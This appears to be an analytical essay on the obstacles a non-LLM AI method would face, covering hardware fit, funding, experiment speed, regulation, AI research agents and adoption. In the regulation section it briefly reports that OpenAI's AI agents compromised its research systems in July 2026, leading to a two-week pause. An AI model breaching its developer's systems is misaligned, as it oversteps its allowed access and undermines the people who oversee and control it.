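A company can reuse its chips only if the new method runs well on them. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

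Her main example is the neural network. Ordinary processors (CPUs) can follow almost any set of instructions, but they fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

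Some engineers had tried to build suitable machines much earlier. Most of the parallel computers for AI in the 1980s favoured logic programming, the popular approach at the time, and the few chips designed for neural networks had too small a market to pay for better versions. The main AI languages, Lisp and Prolog, were also good at handling logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Expert systems may have looked more promising than they were, partly because researchers had the right tools for them.

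Neural networks, and transformers most of all, now have the advantage of training efficiently on existing chips, because nearly all their computation is matrix multiplication. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), this advantage grows because an efficient design attracts more experiments, better tools and more investment, until its dominance starts to look inevitable.

Hooker gives capsule networks as a modern example of an idea held back by hardware. They were designed to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, which convolutional networks do poorly. A capsule network checks whether the parts of an object fit together consistently. It runs reasonably well on a CPU but very poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

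Supporters of almost any failed idea could blame the hardware. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on a different machine, and *The Giant Hippocampus* accepts that the hardware lottery does not prove the alternatives were better. Researchers could test capsule networks on CPUs at a small scale, but they could not easily test whether the method would have pulled ahead at a large scale, as transformers did.

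Predictions about which ideas will lose can also go out of date quickly. One example concerns text diffusion, which applies the method behind image generators to a whole passage at once. In April 2025, *Beyond Moore's Law* suggested that text diffusion might be better than transformers in the long run but lacked efficient hardware. The next month, Google demonstrated a text diffusion model that wrote faster than the company's existing models.

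### How well the alternatives fit present chips

The five non-LLM routes differ a great deal in how much they could reuse.

| Route | Main computation | Fit with present AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | Deep networks trained on large batches of video | Good |
| Continual learning agents | A small update after each new experience | Poor for a single agent |
| Brain-like algorithms | Unknown | Unknown, and poor if they depend on spikes |
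| Neural-symbolic hybrids | A neural network and a logical search | Good for the network; CPUs can run the search |
| Whole-brain emulation | Billions of simulated neurons | Uncertain, and the brain scan has to come first |

LeCun's method has the clearest advantage because the encoder in V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, with about a billion parameters. AMI can therefore use the same chips and much of the same software as LLM companies.

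Sutton's agents are a harder case because they learn from one moment of experience at a time. A GPU can calculate much faster than it can read its memory, so developers usually process many examples together and use each parameter many times after reading it. Suppose a network has *P* parameters, each stored in two bytes, and processes *B* examples at once. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per example, so

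operations per byte read = 2*PB* / 2*P* = *B*

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 990 trillion such operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes. *B* has to be about 295 to use all of the chip's calculating power. An agent that handles one example at a time would use roughly 0.3% of that power.

LLM companies have the same problem when a chatbot writes one word at a time, and they solve it by processing many users' requests together. That works because the users share one set of parameters. If each person had an agent that changed its own parameters every day, the company could not combine their requests as easily. It could let many agents share what they learned, or limit each agent's changes to a small part of the network, but either would depart partly from Sutton's plan.

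Some brain-like methods fit even less well. In a spiking neural network, the artificial neurons send brief pulses, as real neurons do, and are otherwise silent. This can save energy on "neuromorphic" chips, which work the same way. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SpikeGPT, the first language model to use only spiking neurons, which needs about a fifth as much energy on these chips. But its largest version has 216 million parameters, about one eight-hundredth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

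Training is one obstacle. *E2ATST* (2025) reports that mainstream AI chips lack features that would speed up the training of spiking transformers. Developers can instead train an ordinary network on GPUs and convert it into a spiking one. The converted network keeps its accuracy but is usually slow, because it needs many time steps to produce an answer.

Neuromorphic hardware exists at a fairly large scale. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 75 of these machines, and their neurons are far simpler than real ones. No company has a stock of neuromorphic chips comparable to its stock of GPUs, so a method that needed them would have to wait for companies to build many more.

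Researchers can also adapt a method to the chips they have. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents SEAD, in which each part of a network responds only to its neighbours. Its designers split the training into separate small steps so that a GPU can run it like an ordinary convolutional network. They hope future chips will suit the method even better. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, to give chip makers a reason to build it.

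If a method cannot be adapted, the manufacturing delay returns. In 2020, Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. *Vision-centric generative AI models* gives the same timeframe and describes it as too slow to keep up with changes in model design. Hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years. A company as rich as AMI could pay for a chip at Hooker's price, although the most advanced designs now cost far more. Persuading manufacturers to take the risk may be harder, because a chip makes economic sense, according to Hooker, only if it will be used for more than three years.

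### Money and attention

AI is well funded, but most of the money goes to systems like those that already work. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent well over $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. The $1.03 billion that AMI raised in March 2026 is roughly 0.3% of that. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since data centres also serve paying customers and could run other methods later. Still, few groups outside the LLM companies can afford even one large training run.

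Astral Codex Ten expects funding to shift once LLMs stop improving with scale. The 2025 forum post raises a concern about an earlier stage, that someone who has already written the crucial paper might be unable to get funding and might now be building a chatbot for a drive-through restaurant. It also reports that even Sutton finds it hard to raise money for fundamental research, though his reputation helps.

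Both could be right. A method with an impressive result would probably attract money faster than any earlier technology, because so many investors are looking for the next advance, but a method without one may be no better off than neural networks were in the 1980s. Similarly, in the medical cohort, promising papers led to clinical testing about eight times as fast when they had an author from industry.

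The first convincing result can require little hardware, as with AlexNet, which needed only two GPUs. But competition from established methods is a stronger cause of delay now than it was for deep learning in 2012. AlexNet had to beat an image-recognition method that had barely improved for years, while a new method today has to compete with LLMs that get better every few months.

This delay matters least if LLMs keep improving until they become advanced AI, since nobody would then need the alternative. It matters most if they improve for another five years and then stall, because companies would only then start looking for alternatives, and most of the money and talent would have gone to LLMs until that point. How quickly companies could switch would depend on how much progress a few small groups had made by then.

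### Experiments and approval

A drug company spends about eight years testing a new medicine in people, but an AI researcher can test a small network in hours and run hundreds of versions at the same time. This speed is a large advantage for any method that learns from text, video or simulation, and it explains how Muon could go from a published description to use in a trillion-parameter model in seven months.

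Robots and brains are slower to study. If a household robot takes ten minutes to tidy a room, a faster processor won't make it finish sooner. Companies can run many robots at once or use a simulator, though Sutton doubts that simulators are realistic enough. Researchers can't emulate a brain until they have scanned it.

Regulation delays AI far less than it delays drugs. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not have to prove in trials that a model works, as drug makers do. Companies have also begun to delay their own work. After its AI agents compromised its research systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and moved the work to more secure systems. Two weeks is very short compared with eight years, but stronger models could bring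 longer pauses. A new method might face more pauses than LLMs did in their early years, because regulators and safety teams would have less experience with it.

### What AI research agents can speed up

Researchers had little help from AI during any of the historical lags. One indication of how quickly that help is improving is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task models can handle. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues find that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in roughly 22 months.

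OpenAI's measurements of its own research show that its agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers before June 2026. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. A November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. That weakness matters for a new method because someone would have to write inference code for any design that existing software doesn't support.

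How much this shortens a lag depends on how much of the lag consists of work that agents can do. If they speed up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

new lag = old lag × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

The table applies this to a lag of 12 years, the median for the six AI ideas.

| Share of the lag that agents speed up | New lag if they work 10 times as fast | New lag if their part takes no time |
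|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.3 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 6 years |
| 75% | 3.9 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

AI agents would have to do nearly half of the work ten times faster to bring the lag below seven years. Coding and debugging alone probably took less than that share of the time in most of the six cases. LSTM took 18 years to go from paper to product, and much of that time was spent waiting for computing to get cheaper, which faster programming could not have sped up.

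Agents might have helped more with backpropagation, which both Hinton and Werbos's committee doubted at first without testing it properly. A researcher who met similar doubts today could ask an agent to try the method overnight. Such quick tests could shorten the time a good idea stays obscure because nobody has tried it properly.

Choosing which ideas to test is harder to automate. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents produce, and that people decide which results to pursue. One reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is difficult when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as it is for a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up in 2024 but cautions that the increase may be smaller for work that is hard to check.

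Long training runs are another limit. An agent can prepare a run and catch errors early, but if the run needs a month on all of a company's chips, the researchers have to wait a month. OpenAI expects computing power to become a larger constraint as agents remove other bottlenecks. Davidson argues that the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic already rules out the strongest version of this view, that extra research labour makes little difference without extra computing power, but he still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

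The twofold speed-up also comes from a company that was improving LLMs. Its engineers could give agents a large body of working code and familiar tests, while a group with a new method may have neither. That group would also have to pay for the agents. The median OpenAI researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Ten people using that much for 250 days a year would spend $6 million, about an eighth of the $50 million that Adaption Labs raised.

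### From a working system to wide use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between better AI methods, the products that companies build with them and the adoption of those products. Electricity is one of their examples. Factories gained little from it for about 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

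They also question reports that people are adopting AI unusually fast. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Businesses were slower still. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services more than doubled, but only from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025.

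Other evidence points towards faster adoption. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its release. At OpenAI, the median researcher went from modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 to using them every day by mid-August. OpenAI is close to a best case for fast adoption, since its staff build the tools and can use them without approval from a purchasing department or a regulator. A hospital or a bank has more to reorganise and more to lose from mistakes.

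A new method could spread faster than LLMs did if it arrived as a better version of a product people already use. People can use a chatbot without knowing what kind of network produces its answers, just as viewers could watch existing broadcasts on an LCD television. A household robot would not have this advantage.

Slow adoption has little effect on when advanced AI will first exist, because adoption comes after the first working system. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some skills improve only through use in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed years on public roads to find rare dangers, and could expand only as the cars became safer. If a non-LLM system had to learn the same way, slow deployment would also delay the capability. This is most likely for robots and for agents that keep learning after deployment.

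The table compares the main causes of delay for a non-LLM method in December 2026.

| Cause of delay | Where it dominated | For a non-LLM route now |
|---|---|---|
| Missing complementary technology | Virtual reality, early neural networks | Weaker if the method suits GPUs; otherwise unchanged |
| Scarce money | SARS vaccines, neural-network chips | Weaker after a convincing result; unchanged before it |
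| A strong established rival | Electricity generation | Stronger, because LLMs keep improving |
| Slow experiments | Drugs, fusion power | Weaker for software; unchanged for robots and brain scans |
| Manufacturing | The atomic bomb, power stations | Weaker, unless the method needs a new chip |
| Regulation | Drugs, gas power in Britain | Weaker than in those fields; stronger than for earlier AI |
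| Turning an idea into a usable tool | Software engineering methods | Weaker, because agents do some of the work |
| Slow adoption | Psychological therapies, energy | Weaker for chatbots; unchanged where work must be reorganised |
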